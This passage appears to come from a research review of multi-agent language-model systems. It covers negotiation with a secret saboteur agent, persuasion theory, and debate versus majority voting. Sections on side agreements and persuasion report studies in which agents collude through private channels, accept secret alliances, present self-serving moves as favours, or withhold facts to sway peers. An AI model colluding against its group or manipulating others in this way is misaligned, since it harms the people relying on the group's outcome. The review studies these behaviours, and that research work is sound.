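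This exchange resembles vote trading, except that the agents vote once on the whole deal, so no agent can win a concession on one issue and then break its promise on another.

### Why trust did not bring agreement

Sarker and colleagues compared three ways for language-model agents to calculate how much they trust each other. The same five agents negotiated in 20 games in a row, and one of them had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. After each game, every honest agent updated a private trust score for each of the others. Sarker and colleagues report their main results for two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast.

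By the fifth game, the honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest trust score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, depending on the model and method. But identifying the saboteur did not significantly increase agreement. In groups with two hard bargainers, Gemini agents reached a deal in 47.0% of games without trust scores and in 47.0% to 53.0% with them. Grok agents reached a deal in 41.5% of games without trust scores and in 41.0% to 46.5% with them. Every game had at least one deal that was better than the fallback for all four honest agents, and those four had enough votes to pass it.

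The voting rule explains much of the failure. Two rejections defeat a proposal, so if the saboteur rejects it, a single honest agent can block it. In about 90% of the Gemini groups' failed games with trust scores, one hard bargainer and the saboteur together blocked a proposal that would have benefited all four honest agents. For Grok, the share was at most 48%. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive. One agent wrongly reasoned that the deal would fail however it voted, because the saboteur would never accept.

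The researchers then added instructions on how to use the scores, telling agents that a deal from trusted agents is probably close to the best available and that a proposer who has already lost one agent's vote should satisfy everyone else. Compared with scores alone, the instructions raised Grok's agreement rate by 21 to 33 points in groups with one hard bargainer, depending on the scoring method. In groups with two, the rise was 5 to 11 points and could be due to chance. Gemini formed more accurate trust scores than Grok, but the instructions did not significantly change its agreement rate.

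The instructions mainly changed how Grok used its scores, not how accurate the scores were. When the researchers gave instructed agents the scores that uninstructed agents had formed, Grok's agreement rate in groups with one hard bargainer rose from 35.5% to 66.0% under one scoring method. The same instructions did not reliably help when the scores were all 0.5 or random. As in Ali's games, the agents already had the information they needed but did not work out for themselves what it meant for the vote.

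The prompts made disagreement more likely by instructing hard bargainers to reject, by default, any deal that only just beat their fallback. Other models agreed far more often. Without trust scores, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a deal in 94.5% of games and GPT-5.4 mini in 95.5%. However, a high rate isn't always a good sign, because agents sometimes accept less than their fallback. This happened in 14.7% of GPT-5.4 mini's deals, and in 67.8% with its reasoning turned off.

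Agreement may be easier with only two agents. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026), pairs of agents reached a deal in about 93% to 100% of trials, depending on the model and the bargaining procedure. In a task with three agents, only 4.2% of trials succeeded, but the researchers treat that task as a failed experiment, so it doesn't show how much harder bargaining becomes when a third agent joins.

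### Putting an option in view

A bargaining proposal can influence an agent just by making it aware of an option. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), agents played governments, companies and other parties affected by AI policy. Each agent could propose a joint action to named partners, stating what it offered and what it needed, and the partners could accept, reject or counter the proposal.

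The researchers took 121 cases in which an agent had accepted a proposal. In each case, they restarted the agent from the same point and changed only what it read. A separate model, which did not know what the agent had read, judged whether the agent then took the proposed action.

| What the agent read | Agents that took the action |
|---|---|
| No proposal | 5.8% |
| The partner's full pitch | 35.5% |
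| The action, named as an available option | 40.5% |

Adding a pitch had no detectable effect beyond that of naming the option. The bare option had a 5-point advantage, but this could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 12.8 points in its favour to 2.5 points in favour of the pitch. In the debates on exam and values questions, by contrast, reasons usually moved listeners more than bare answers did. A listener in a debate typically knows the possible answers already, while an agent choosing a policy action may not have thought of the one its partner suggests.

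Naming an option also had little effect in Ali's games, where the proposer's list already included the requester's plan. Without the counts, the proposer offered that plan in only 4 of 60 games. Naming an option may therefore work mainly when the agent has not yet considered it.

Le and colleagues tested only one recipient model, DeepSeek-V3, and only proposals that agents had already accepted. Arguments might matter more for proposals that an agent is inclined to refuse.

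No agent changed its broader position in three simulated discussions of the 2022 US export controls on semiconductors, each with 10 or 13 agents and ten rounds. Agents assigned to represent a government or a chipmaker may have had little freedom to change sides. The transcripts nevertheless include 14 claims of a changed position, 12 of which only restated the position "expand". In *Believed but Not Said*, by contrast, agents' private answers changed more than the transcript showed.

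The prompt strongly affected which alliances formed. With the default instructions, none of 77 accepted proposals linked a US actor with a Chinese one, compared with 37 of 72 when the researchers asked agents to include a partner from the opposing bloc. Alliances in such a simulation are therefore weak evidence of which partners real governments would choose.

### Side agreements

Even in a group with a common goal, a few agents can make a private deal that serves only themselves. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *COLOSSEUM*, using cooperative tasks such as dividing software jobs among engineers. The group's score rises when agents complete more jobs or more important ones, and falls when a job is costly for the agent that takes it or when two agents claim the same job. The researchers gave two agents a private channel and measured each agent's regret, meaning how much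 more it could have earned by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. The pair has an advantage if its average regret is lower than the other agents'.

Across 19 models, the channel had a clearer effect on what agents said than on what they gained. When agents were not told to collude, a language-model judge rated their conversations an average of 0.51 points more collusive with the channel, on a scale from 0 to 5. The pair's advantage rose by 0.31 on average, but the 95% interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on it. Some of this talk looks harmless, such as when one agent privately tells another which job it is taking so that they don't both claim it.

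When the researchers instructed the pair to maximise its joint reward, the pair gained an advantage in 15 of the 19 models. The harm to the group depended partly on which agents colluded. In a hospital task, coalitions that included the agent controlling shared supplies could serve themselves while the group's regret stayed close to its normal level (0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1). Coalitions of departments without that agent sometimes raised the group's regret as high as 0.19. When coalitions that included the supply agent aimed to damage the group even if they also harmed themselves, the group's regret reached 0.16 to 0.30.

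Nakamura and colleagues also had colluding agents present their proposals as favours and ask for something in return. They tested this on the software task with three models and three communication networks. On average, the tactic lowered the coalition's regret in three of the nine combinations and raised it in six, in one case to 2.77 times its usual level. It often failed because the colluders claimed the same job and incurred the penalty for duplicates. Each average comes from only five runs, so the individual figures are uncertain.

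The favour could be persuasion presented as a trade. In one conversation, a colluder told another agent that a testing job suited that agent's free hours, which left a lighter job for the colluder, but the colluder promised nothing in return.

A side agreement also requires a willing partner. Under the standard wording in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), each model either accepted every invitation to a secret alliance or refused every one. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 most often invited Claude Sonnet 4.5, which always refused, so they formed far fewer alliances than they sought.

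### Vote trading remains untested

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which language-model agents trade votes across separate ballots. Jones cites laboratory studies of vote trading among people, but the closest experiments on language models each leave out an essential part:

- *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) measures how often an agent votes for another that supported it in the previous round. But a returned vote may only mean that the agent likes the other's new proposal, and neither agent has to promise anything.
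- In *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026), simulated legislators vote on 100 bills, and interest groups offer them contributions. The bills help some districts and harm others, which gives legislators reasons to trade, but the procedure has no stage for trading votes.
- *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) tests whether a model can find the ballot that improves its own outcome in a single election, so it has no second issue to trade on.
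- Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, tested whether agents form groups that no member would prefer to leave. They did so in 41.8% of cases with an ordinary prompt and in 73.2% with a prompt that guided them through the comparison. The agents chose partners but did not trade votes.

Much of the theory therefore remains untested on language models. Nobody has shown whether agents would find a profitable trade between two bills, or whether they would turn it down if a third agent would lose more than the traders gained. Nobody has shown whether agents facing Riker and Brams's six bills would trade until all of them were worse off, or whether agents would keep a promise after getting what they wanted. The effects of vote markets, quadratic voting and binding payments are also unknown, as is how language-model delegates would bargain in a moral parliament.

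The existing experiments offer only hints. Under majority rule, Ali's agents passed deals that harmed a third group, so agents that trade votes might also ignore outsiders. Honest reporting may depend on the model. Albayaydh and Zhao ran an auction in which bidding one's true value is always the best strategy. One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials, while the other did so only once, though its bids were usually close.

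The example with two bills and three agents would make a simple first test. The agents would vote once without communicating and again after the two sponsors had talked in private. Asking each agent separately what it thinks of the bills would help distinguish a trade from persuasion, because a trade should change an agent's vote but not its opinion. If the bills came up one after the other, the second vote would show whether the sponsor whose bill had already passed kept its promise.

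## Using a model of the other agents

An agent that can predict how others will respond can plan how to influence them instead of just stating its view. To predict their responses, it needs a model of them, meaning a representation of what they know, what they want or what they will do. In Ali's bargaining games, a proposer that predicted the votes could have avoided the vetoes.

### Choosing whom to approach

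The automated agent in the office vote on energy settings has an unusually complete model of the other voters, because it runs the vote and sees everyone's ranking. Option 1 uses the least energy and option 2 the most. The table shows how many points each group of voters gives each option under the Borda rule.

| Voters | Ranking, best first | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
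| 2 | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 1, 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 16 | 13 | 10 |

Option 2 wins before the agent persuades anyone. Hazon and colleagues allow the agent to approach only voters who would prefer the new winner to the old one. It persuades two voters from the first row to switch to 3, 1, 4, 2, which gives option 1 the 17 points it needs to win.

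Sending messages can take time or money, so the researchers also look for the smallest set of voters who need to be persuaded. Here, one voter is enough. If a voter from the first row switches to 1, 3, 4, 2, option 1 gains two points and again reaches 17. But that voter has to make a bigger concession, ranking option 1 above their real favourite, option 3.

Some voters may refuse, so the researchers also ask whether a plan is safe, meaning that whichever voters accept, the result either stays the same or improves for the sender and everyone who accepted. The two-voter plan is safe because if only one voter accepts, options 1 and 2 tie at 16, and the tie-breaking rule picks either the old winner or the better option.

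Other plans can backfire if only some of the agents follow them. Under the veto rule, each voter rejects one option, and the option with the fewest rejections wins. Suppose 11 agents are choosing a warehouse site. Site A has 2 rejections, B has 1, C has none and D has 8, so C wins. Five of the agents that rejected D rank the sites A, C, B, D from best to worst. To make A win, a sender asks three of them to reject C instead and two to reject B. If all five agree, A has 2 rejections and every other site has 3. But if only the three asked to reject C agree, B wins, and those three get a site they like less than C.

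Under the Borda rule, all the problems Hazon and colleagues pose are NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly, but this gives voters little protection in practice. In tests with 32 voters and eight options, a shortcut method picked the voters with the most room to raise the desired option and lower the current winner. When rankings were random, it succeeded as often as a search through every possible set of voters and was about 500 times faster.

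The agent's advantage depends on it being the only one that sees the ballots. If the two voters in the second row learned of its plan, they could switch their ballots to 2, 4, 3, 1. Option 2, which they prefer, would then win by 18 points to 15.

### Choosing what evidence to produce

A sender can also plan to change beliefs, even those of a listener that reasons perfectly and knows what the sender wants. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender does this by choosing what evidence will be produced. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

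Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does better with one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants:

- 30 are guilty, and the investigation points to guilt for all of them.
- 70 are innocent, and the investigation points to guilt for 30 of them and clears 40.

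When the investigation points to guilt, the defendant is therefore guilty half the time, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge reasons correctly but convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty. The verdict is right in 70% of cases, the same as if the judge acquitted everyone, so only the prosecutor gains from the investigation.

The laws of probability limit how often the prosecutor can win a conviction, because the judge's average belief after the investigation must equal the belief before it. Here, 60% × 50% + 40% × 0% = 30%. If the starting probability is p and the judge convicts at a probability of t or more, with t above p, the highest possible conviction rate is p/t. A more demanding listener therefore gets better evidence. For example, a judge who required 90% certainty would convict in only 33% of cases, and 90% of those defendants would be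 guilty.

The prosecutor also has to choose the investigation before knowing its outcome and report that outcome in full. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) points out that language-model advisers usually speak after seeing the relevant information and can't bind themselves to a reporting policy, a situation economists call cheap talk.

In the standard model of cheap talk, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The adviser knows it and wants the listener to act on a slightly higher number. If the adviser wants a number 0.12 above the truth, it can credibly say only whether the truth is below or above 0.26. The listener then acts on the middle of the range, 0.13 or 0.63. When the truth is exactly 0.26, the adviser's ideal is 0.38, halfway between the two, so it has no reason to prefer either message. If the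 adviser wants a number only 0.04 above the truth, it can credibly distinguish four ranges. If it wants a number 0.25 or more above the truth, it can't credibly say anything.

*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) tries to avoid the need for advance commitment by having a language model describe its reporting policy in the conversation. The listener still needs a reason to believe that description.

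### Several voters

A single listener that reasons correctly can't expect to lose by receiving evidence, because it could always ignore the evidence. A voter doesn't have this protection, since the others' votes may bind it. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives an example in which evidence makes every voter worse off.

Three voters decide by majority on a proposal that benefits exactly one of them, and each is equally likely to benefit. The proposal is worth 1.1 to that voter and −1 to each of the others. Without evidence, each voter expects (1.1 − 1 − 1) / 3 = −0.3 and votes no. If the voters knew who would benefit, the other two would vote the proposal down.

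A sender that wants the proposal to pass can design a test that always identifies one of the two losers, chosen at random. Each of the other two voters then has an even chance of being the winner and expects to gain 0.05, so both vote yes and the proposal always passes. Before the test, every voter's expected loss from this outcome is 0.3 compared with rejecting the proposal, even though the test never gives false information and each voter responds to it correctly.

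A unanimity rule would block this proposal, because the identified loser would vote no. Alonso and Câmara also prove more generally that voters all prefer unanimity to any other voting threshold if they would agree once they knew the truth, and if they agree on which circumstances make the proposal better or worse. They prefer it because it can force the sender to provide more informative evidence. The result depends on this agreement. In Ali's games, where interests conflicted, unanimity mostly prevented deals.

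These results also assume that all voters see the same evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that their method doesn't extend easily to private messages when the listeners care about one another's actions, as members of a committee do.

### When the listener can bargain

The judge has to accept whatever investigation the prosecutor chooses. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) considers a listener that can negotiate over the information it will receive. In one example, a professor grades students for a recruiter, and a third of the students are excellent. The professor gains 1 for every student hired. The recruiter gains 1 for every excellent student hired and loses 1 for every weak one.

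With honest grades, the professor and the recruiter each gain an average of 1/3 per student. If the professor also recommends half of the weak students, the professor gains 2/3 and the recruiter gains nothing. But the recruiter can ignore the grades and hire nobody, which leaves both with nothing. If the recruiter can commit in advance to ignoring any grading policy that isn't honest, the professor does best by grading honestly.

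Lin and colleagues ran an abstract version of this game on OpenAI's o3 model, with 12 runs for each set-up. When the same agent always made the proposals, it averaged 0.66 out of a possible 0.67. When the two agents took turns, the one whose proposal was accepted averaged 0.49, compared with 0.33 for an equal split. Making the proposal therefore gave an agent a large advantage, separate from any advantage of knowing the truth. The prompts told the agents to be rational and self-interested and gave them all the payoffs, so the experiment doesn't show how they would bargain with a peer whose goals they had to guess.

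### A test of planning from a model of the listener

An agent that doesn't know its listener's goals must first ask useful questions, then use the answers. Psychologists call reasoning about others' beliefs and desires "theory of mind". In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) define "planning theory of mind" as the ability to use such reasoning to change what someone else does, and test it with a persuasion game called MindGames.

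In each game, a persuader and a listener discuss three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the listener doesn't know four of them. The researchers set up the game so that the listener's choice depends on what it learns:

- With no new facts, it chooses proposal C.
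- With all the facts, it chooses proposal B.
- With two particular facts, and without two others, it chooses proposal A, which is the one the persuader wants.

The listener is a program that always picks the best proposal according to its values and the facts it has. It answers questions about its knowledge and values but volunteers nothing, and rhetoric has no effect on it. A persuader loses if it reveals no facts or all of them, and revealing facts at random wins at most 7.5% of the time. The persuader sees the listener's values and knowledge from the start in the revealed condition, but has to ask about them in the hidden condition.

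The first study compared 124 people with several language models. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of games in the revealed condition but was not reliably better than chance in the hidden one. The sequel, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), tested the newer o3 and added two experiments with human listeners. The listeners played a role with assigned values in one experiment and used their own values in the other. The table shows how often the listener chose the persuader's proposal.

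| Listener | Human persuader, hidden | Human persuader, revealed | o3, hidden | o3, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29% | 22% | 6% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | 34% | 35% | 51% | 66% |
| Person with own values | 37% | 54% | 43% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 could work out which facts to reveal when it was told the listener's values and knowledge, but not when it had to find them out. In the hidden condition, people asked an average of 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts. Because o3 revealed so many facts, it was likely to include one that undermined its case.

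Yet o3 won 51% of games against human listeners who had assigned values it couldn't see, even though it asked only 0.4 questions per game. Moore and colleagues calculated that o3 would have won only 2% of those games if the program had made the choices after the same conversations.

People were easier to persuade than the program was, partly because they could volunteer what they knew and wanted. They may also have gone along with the persuader when two proposals looked equally good to them, while the program always kept its first choice. The listeners with assigned values never made a choice that was worse for them than the program's would have been, so bad decisions don't explain the difference. In the last experiment, o3 could also try to change what people valued.

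The results with human listeners are less certain than those with the program. The researchers excluded many games because the listener's first choice didn't match the listener's values, so o3's score of 94% is based on only 18 games. In the hidden condition, o3's lead over human persuaders could be due to chance. o3 may have failed against the program because it lacked a usable model of the listener, but it may also have had trouble planning over several turns or dealing with an uncooperative partner.

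Newer models may do better. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan a series of actions that would lead other agents to hold particular beliefs, without persuading them in conversation. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks, more than the human participants. Wrong answers to questions about others' beliefs predicted failure on these tasks for some models, but not for GPT-5.

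Language-model agents in a committee may resemble human listeners more than they resemble perfectly rational programs, since Zhao and colleagues found that even meaningless padding made language models easier to persuade. If so, an agent could have a lot of influence without an accurate model of its peers.

### Learning to influence

Agents can also learn to influence others by trial and error. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, studied this before language models became common. In 2019, Natasha Jaques and colleagues gave agents in simple games an extra reward for affecting what other agents did. The reward compares a peer's probable actions after the agent's move, p, with what they would be on average across all the moves the agent might have made, q:

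reward = Σ p(a) ln[p(a) / q(a)]

Suppose a peer goes left 50% of the time on average, but 90% of the time after the agent makes a certain move. The agent's reward for that move is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37. If the move doesn't change the peer's probability of going left, the reward is zero. In one game, an agent learned to move only when it was going after apples, so the others could tell from its movements that food was nearby.

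The formula rewards an agent as much for misleading a peer as for informing it. But the peer is learning too, and can start to ignore a signal if following it leads to poor results. This protection is weaker in a single committee decision, where the peer has no time to learn.

Another method, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, anticipates how the other agent will learn. An ordinary learner adjusts its strategy to do well against its peer's current strategy. Foerster's learner, called LOLA, adjusts its strategy to do well against the one its peer will have after the peer's next learning step. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two strategies and V₁ and V₂ the agents' expected rewards, the first agent tries to increase

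V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂

Here η is the size of the peer's learning step. The direction of that step depends on the first agent's behavior, so the first agent can act in a way that teaches the peer to act in the first agent's favor. This was tested on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Ordinary learners ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA learners mostly learned to cooperate and to answer defection with defection.

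Researchers now train language models to persuade in a similar way. Cheng and You (2025) used the theory of Bayesian persuasion to build training tasks from records of people persuading one another (*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*). Reinforcement learning made even small models significantly more persuasive.

How well an agent persuades also depends on the listeners it was trained against. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trained three models against either listeners that reasoned perfectly or a mixture of listeners. The models trained on the mixture changed beliefs more in later tests. They seem to have learned to anticipate counterarguments and to use weak evidence more carefully. Perfect reasoners may therefore be a poor model of the listeners an agent will meet.

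A sender may be able to learn what it needs just by watching what the listener does. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) studies a listener that also consults a source the sender can't see. In each round, the sender chooses how to report, the listener chooses between two actions, and the sender sees only that choice. Over T rounds, the sender's total loss, compared with a sender that knew how the listener's other source worked, grows roughly as T^(3/4). The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. A sender might have time to learn this way from a committee that meets every day, but not from one that meets only once.

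### Telling a peer what it lacks

When agents share a goal, a model of what the others know can help the whole group. In a hidden-profile task, agents that mention facts at random rarely reveal all the private ones. If each agent knows which of its facts the others lack, it can mention those first.

The same knowledge can help an agent harm the group if the agent's goals conflict with the group's. An agent that knows which fact would change a peer's mind can withhold it, as the persuader in MindGames must do to win. In bargaining, an agent that knows the lowest offer its partner will accept can exaggerate its own needs to push the partner down to that offer.

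Even when agents share a goal, a correct model of the others doesn't guarantee good decisions. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on household tasks and calendar scheduling in which agents had different information. On matched scheduling cases, Claude identified every agent's beliefs correctly but produced the best plan given those beliefs in only 67.9% of cases. In the household tasks, telling a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model what its partner believed raised its success rate from 55% to 75%. A 4-billion-parameter version correctly answered every question about the beliefs it was given, but completed only 20% of the tasks that depended on them. Similarly, the agents in Sarker and colleagues' negotiations usually identified the saboteur but didn't use this when they voted.

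Agents can also fail to coordinate when each adjusts to what it expects the other to do. Suppose two agents have to check a roof and a lease, and each would normally start with the roof. If each expects the other to start there, both switch to the lease and nobody checks the roof. If only one of them makes this prediction, they divide the work correctly. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) studies this problem and argues that how deeply an agent reasons about its partner has to fit how deeply the partner reasons about it.

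*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) warns against inferring that agents model one another from better coordination, frequent mentions of their partners, or correct predictions that a partner will continue what it is already doing. Agents may coordinate well simply because they share information. Li and colleagues' agents, for example, solved most hidden-profile tasks once they had to state all their facts, without having to work out what the others lacked. A model of the others becomes more useful when there are too many facts to list.

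## When discussion beats a plain vote

Discussion makes agents more accurate only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. Suppose agents are right 70% of the time, and discussion corrects 30% of their wrong answers but spoils only 15% of their right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it corrects 90 of the 300 wrong ones and spoils 105 of the 700 right ones. Accuracy falls by 1.5 percentage points because there were more right answers to spoil.

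If a is the agents' accuracy before discussion, c the share of wrong answers that discussion corrects and s the share of right answers it spoils, accuracy changes by (1 − a)c − as. Discussion breaks even when c/s = a/(1 − a). To break even, agents that are right 70% of the time need a correction rate 2.3 times the spoiling rate, and agents that are right 90% of the time need one nine times as high. Agents that are right 40% of the time can gain even if their spoiling rate is somewhat higher than their correction rate. Discussion can therefore help most on hard questions.

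Individual agents can also become more accurate without improving the group's decision. If three of five agents are right and they win over the other two, average accuracy rises from 60% to 100%, but the majority was already right. In experiments by Hao and colleagues, on the 1,040 questions that had divided their five agents, individual accuracy was 42.2% after reflection and 45.9% after debate with full reasoning, but the group's vote was equally accurate after both.

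### A theorem about debate

Choi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the corrections and new errors produced by discussion cancel out exactly on average. In their proof, an agent adds a point to an answer each time it hears a peer give that answer. Suppose an agent has 3 points for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads one peer's answer, which is also right 60% of the time. The agent's chance of answering correctly rises to 67% (4 of 6 points) if the peer is right and falls to 50% (3 of 6 points) if the peer is wrong. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the average is still 60%.

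- If the peer is right, the points become 4 and 2, and the probability rises to 66.7%.
- If the peer is wrong, the points become 3 and 3, and the probability falls to 50%.

The average is 0.6 × 66.7% + 0.4 × 50% = 60%, which is where the agent started. A single debate can move the agent towards the truth or away from it, but over many debates the changes average out to zero. Mathematicians call this kind of process a martingale.

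The result holds only if the peers an agent reads are, on average, exactly as likely to be right as the agent. Identical agents that all read one another's answers meet this condition. If the peer in the example were right 80% of the time, the agent's expected accuracy would rise to 63.3%. The rule also gives every answer the same weight, however confident or well argued, and does not allow for the agent checking the peer's reasoning.

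Under these assumptions, debate leaves each agent's expected accuracy unchanged but makes the final vote less accurate. If three agents each start with 3 points for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, and vote separately, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If they first read all three answers, add the points and answer again, each agent is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is right 64.2% of the time. Many more rounds would lower this to about 63%. The vote gets worse because a first round of mostly wrong answers misleads all three agents at once, so they are less able to outvote one another's mistakes.

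In the researchers' experiments with five agents, the plain vote beat the best form of debate by about 3 points on Qwen2.5-7B, and by 72.4% to 69.9% on Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen result depends heavily on one of the seven tests, simple arithmetic, on which the vote scored 99% and the same form of debate 76%. Five debating agents did worse on that test than a single agent, which scored 81%. Over the other six tests, debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. On Llama, the vote won six of the seven tests.

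When every Qwen agent read all the others' answers, average accuracy fell as the debate went on, from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, did no better in debate than in a plain vote on the two tests it took. When the agents had different roles, such as doctor and programmer, debate beat the vote by about 2 points on medical questions but lost by almost 5 on school mathematics.

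Choi and colleagues also calculated how well debate could do if agents never gave up a right answer. With Qwen, five rounds of this debate reached 82.9% accuracy, well above the plain vote. But the researchers needed the answer key to decide which answers to protect. When they used the previous round's majority answer instead of the key, accuracy reached about 76%, which beat ordinary debate but not the plain vote.

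### Arguments that outweigh a vote

If agents can recognise a good argument, one agent with strong evidence can overturn a wrong majority. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (2025) gives conditions under which this makes debate better than the first vote. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) summarise the main ones in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*: at least one agent must start with an answer that fits the truth better than any alternative, and the agents must update on one another's messages by Bayes' rule.

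Suppose two agents argue weakly for moving to a new warehouse, and a third produces a detailed calculation in favour of renewing the lease. Moving would win a plain vote by two to one. But suppose each weak argument is 1.5 times as likely to arise if moving is better, and the calculation is 10 times as likely to arise if renewing is better. A listener that starts at even odds should then end at 10 to 2.25 in favour of renewing, or 82%.

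The proof also assumes that what each agent writes next depends only on the truth, not on what the others have written. This is plausible for first answers from different sources, but not for later messages, which respond to earlier ones. An agent that treated the later messages as independent would double-count evidence.

Listeners can also mistake a bad argument for a good one. Hao and colleagues tested this on 500 cases, which they drew from questions on which debate had apparently misled GPT-4o. A peer gave a wrong answer, and the researchers varied what came with it:

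| What the peer gave | GPT-4o adopted the answer | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| The answer with general text that solved nothing | 78% | 12% | 36% |
| The answer with plausible but wrong reasoning | 87% | 37% | 54% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash discounted the empty text, but plausible wrong reasoning was the most persuasive message for all three models, so an argument can outweigh a vote without being sound. However, the messages differed in length, and the rates would be lower on ordinary questions.

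Yoa and colleagues therefore use discussion only when an agent seems unsure. One agent answers first, and the system checks the probabilities the model gave the words in its answer. If any word had a low probability, or the probability was spread across many possible words, a second agent criticises the answer and the first revises it. If the first agent is still unsure, a third offers support.

The break-even formula shows why this can work. On a mathematics test, two models were right 85.5% of the time when their confidence was at least 0.99, and 50.9% of the time when it was below 0.5. To break even, discussion of the confident answers would need a correction rate about six times the spoiling rate, while discussion of the doubtful ones would need the two rates to be about equal.

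On that test, MATH-500, the method scored 87.2% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 86.4% for a plain vote among seven answers. The difference is four questions out of 500, but the method used about a fifth as much text. On harder mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 mini scored 86.6% with the method and 84.7% with the vote. The comparison has no control in which an agent rechecks its answer without discussion, so part of these gains may come from the first agent rechecking its own answer.

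### Confidence and variety

Agents could also give more weight to answers from confident peers. Suppose the earlier agent, with 3 points for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, has a peer that is more confident when it is right. A right answer from the peer adds 1.5 points, and a wrong answer adds only 0.5. The agent's expected accuracy then rises from 60% to 63.4%. If the peer is more confident when it is wrong, and the weights are reversed, expected accuracy falls to 56.6%.

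Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, prove that expected accuracy generally rises if more confident answers are more likely to be right. But language models often sound sure of wrong answers, so just asking them for a confidence score may achieve little. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, let agents see one another's confidence scores and found no significant effect on accuracy. Zhu and colleagues instead trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, rewarding them for right answers and for confidence that matched their accuracy. They trained the models in debates, so the models could also learn how much to rely on others' scores.

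The same researchers tried to make it more likely that at least one agent would start with the right answer. They drew ten answers to each question and chose five, including as many different answers as possible. The share of questions with at least one right starting answer rose from 79% to 91% with Qwen and from 74% to 90% with Llama.

This method deliberately discards information about how common each answer was. Suppose six of ten answers name the right warehouse site, two name a second site, and a third and fourth site get one each. A selection of five that covers all four sites contains the right one only once or twice, so the agents have to recognise it by its reasoning rather than its popularity. The proof that variety helps assumes that a group becomes no less likely to succeed as the number of different answers grows. In the experiments, selecting for variety without any training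 beat the plain vote in six of eight comparisons on Qwen and five of eight on Llama, but the vote used only five answers, while the selection drew on ten.

Debate that combined trained confidence with varied starting answers beat the vote in all 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 7.1 points. The vote appears to come from the untrained models, so part of this gain could come from better first answers. A more informative comparison is with models trained to choose the best answer in a debate but not to state accurate confidence. Confidence training added about 2 points on Qwen and 1 point on Llama over those models, averaged across six benchmarks.

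### Training for debate

An agent that checks the answers it reads can add information to the discussion. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the counting rule so that the agent also adds points based on its own critique of the other answers. In the earlier example, the agent starts with 3 of its 5 points on the right answer. Suppose its critique adds one point, which goes to the right answer 80% of the time, and the peer's answer adds one point as before. The agent then expects to have 4.4 of 7 points on the right answer, which raises its accuracy from 60% to 62.9%.

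The next round adds less, even if the critique is just as good, because each new point counts for less as the total grows. If the critique kept the same advantage over the agent's current accuracy, the second round would add 2.2 points and the third 1.8. The agents also read increasingly similar messages and make increasingly similar mistakes. This would explain why debates often peak after a round or two and then get worse.

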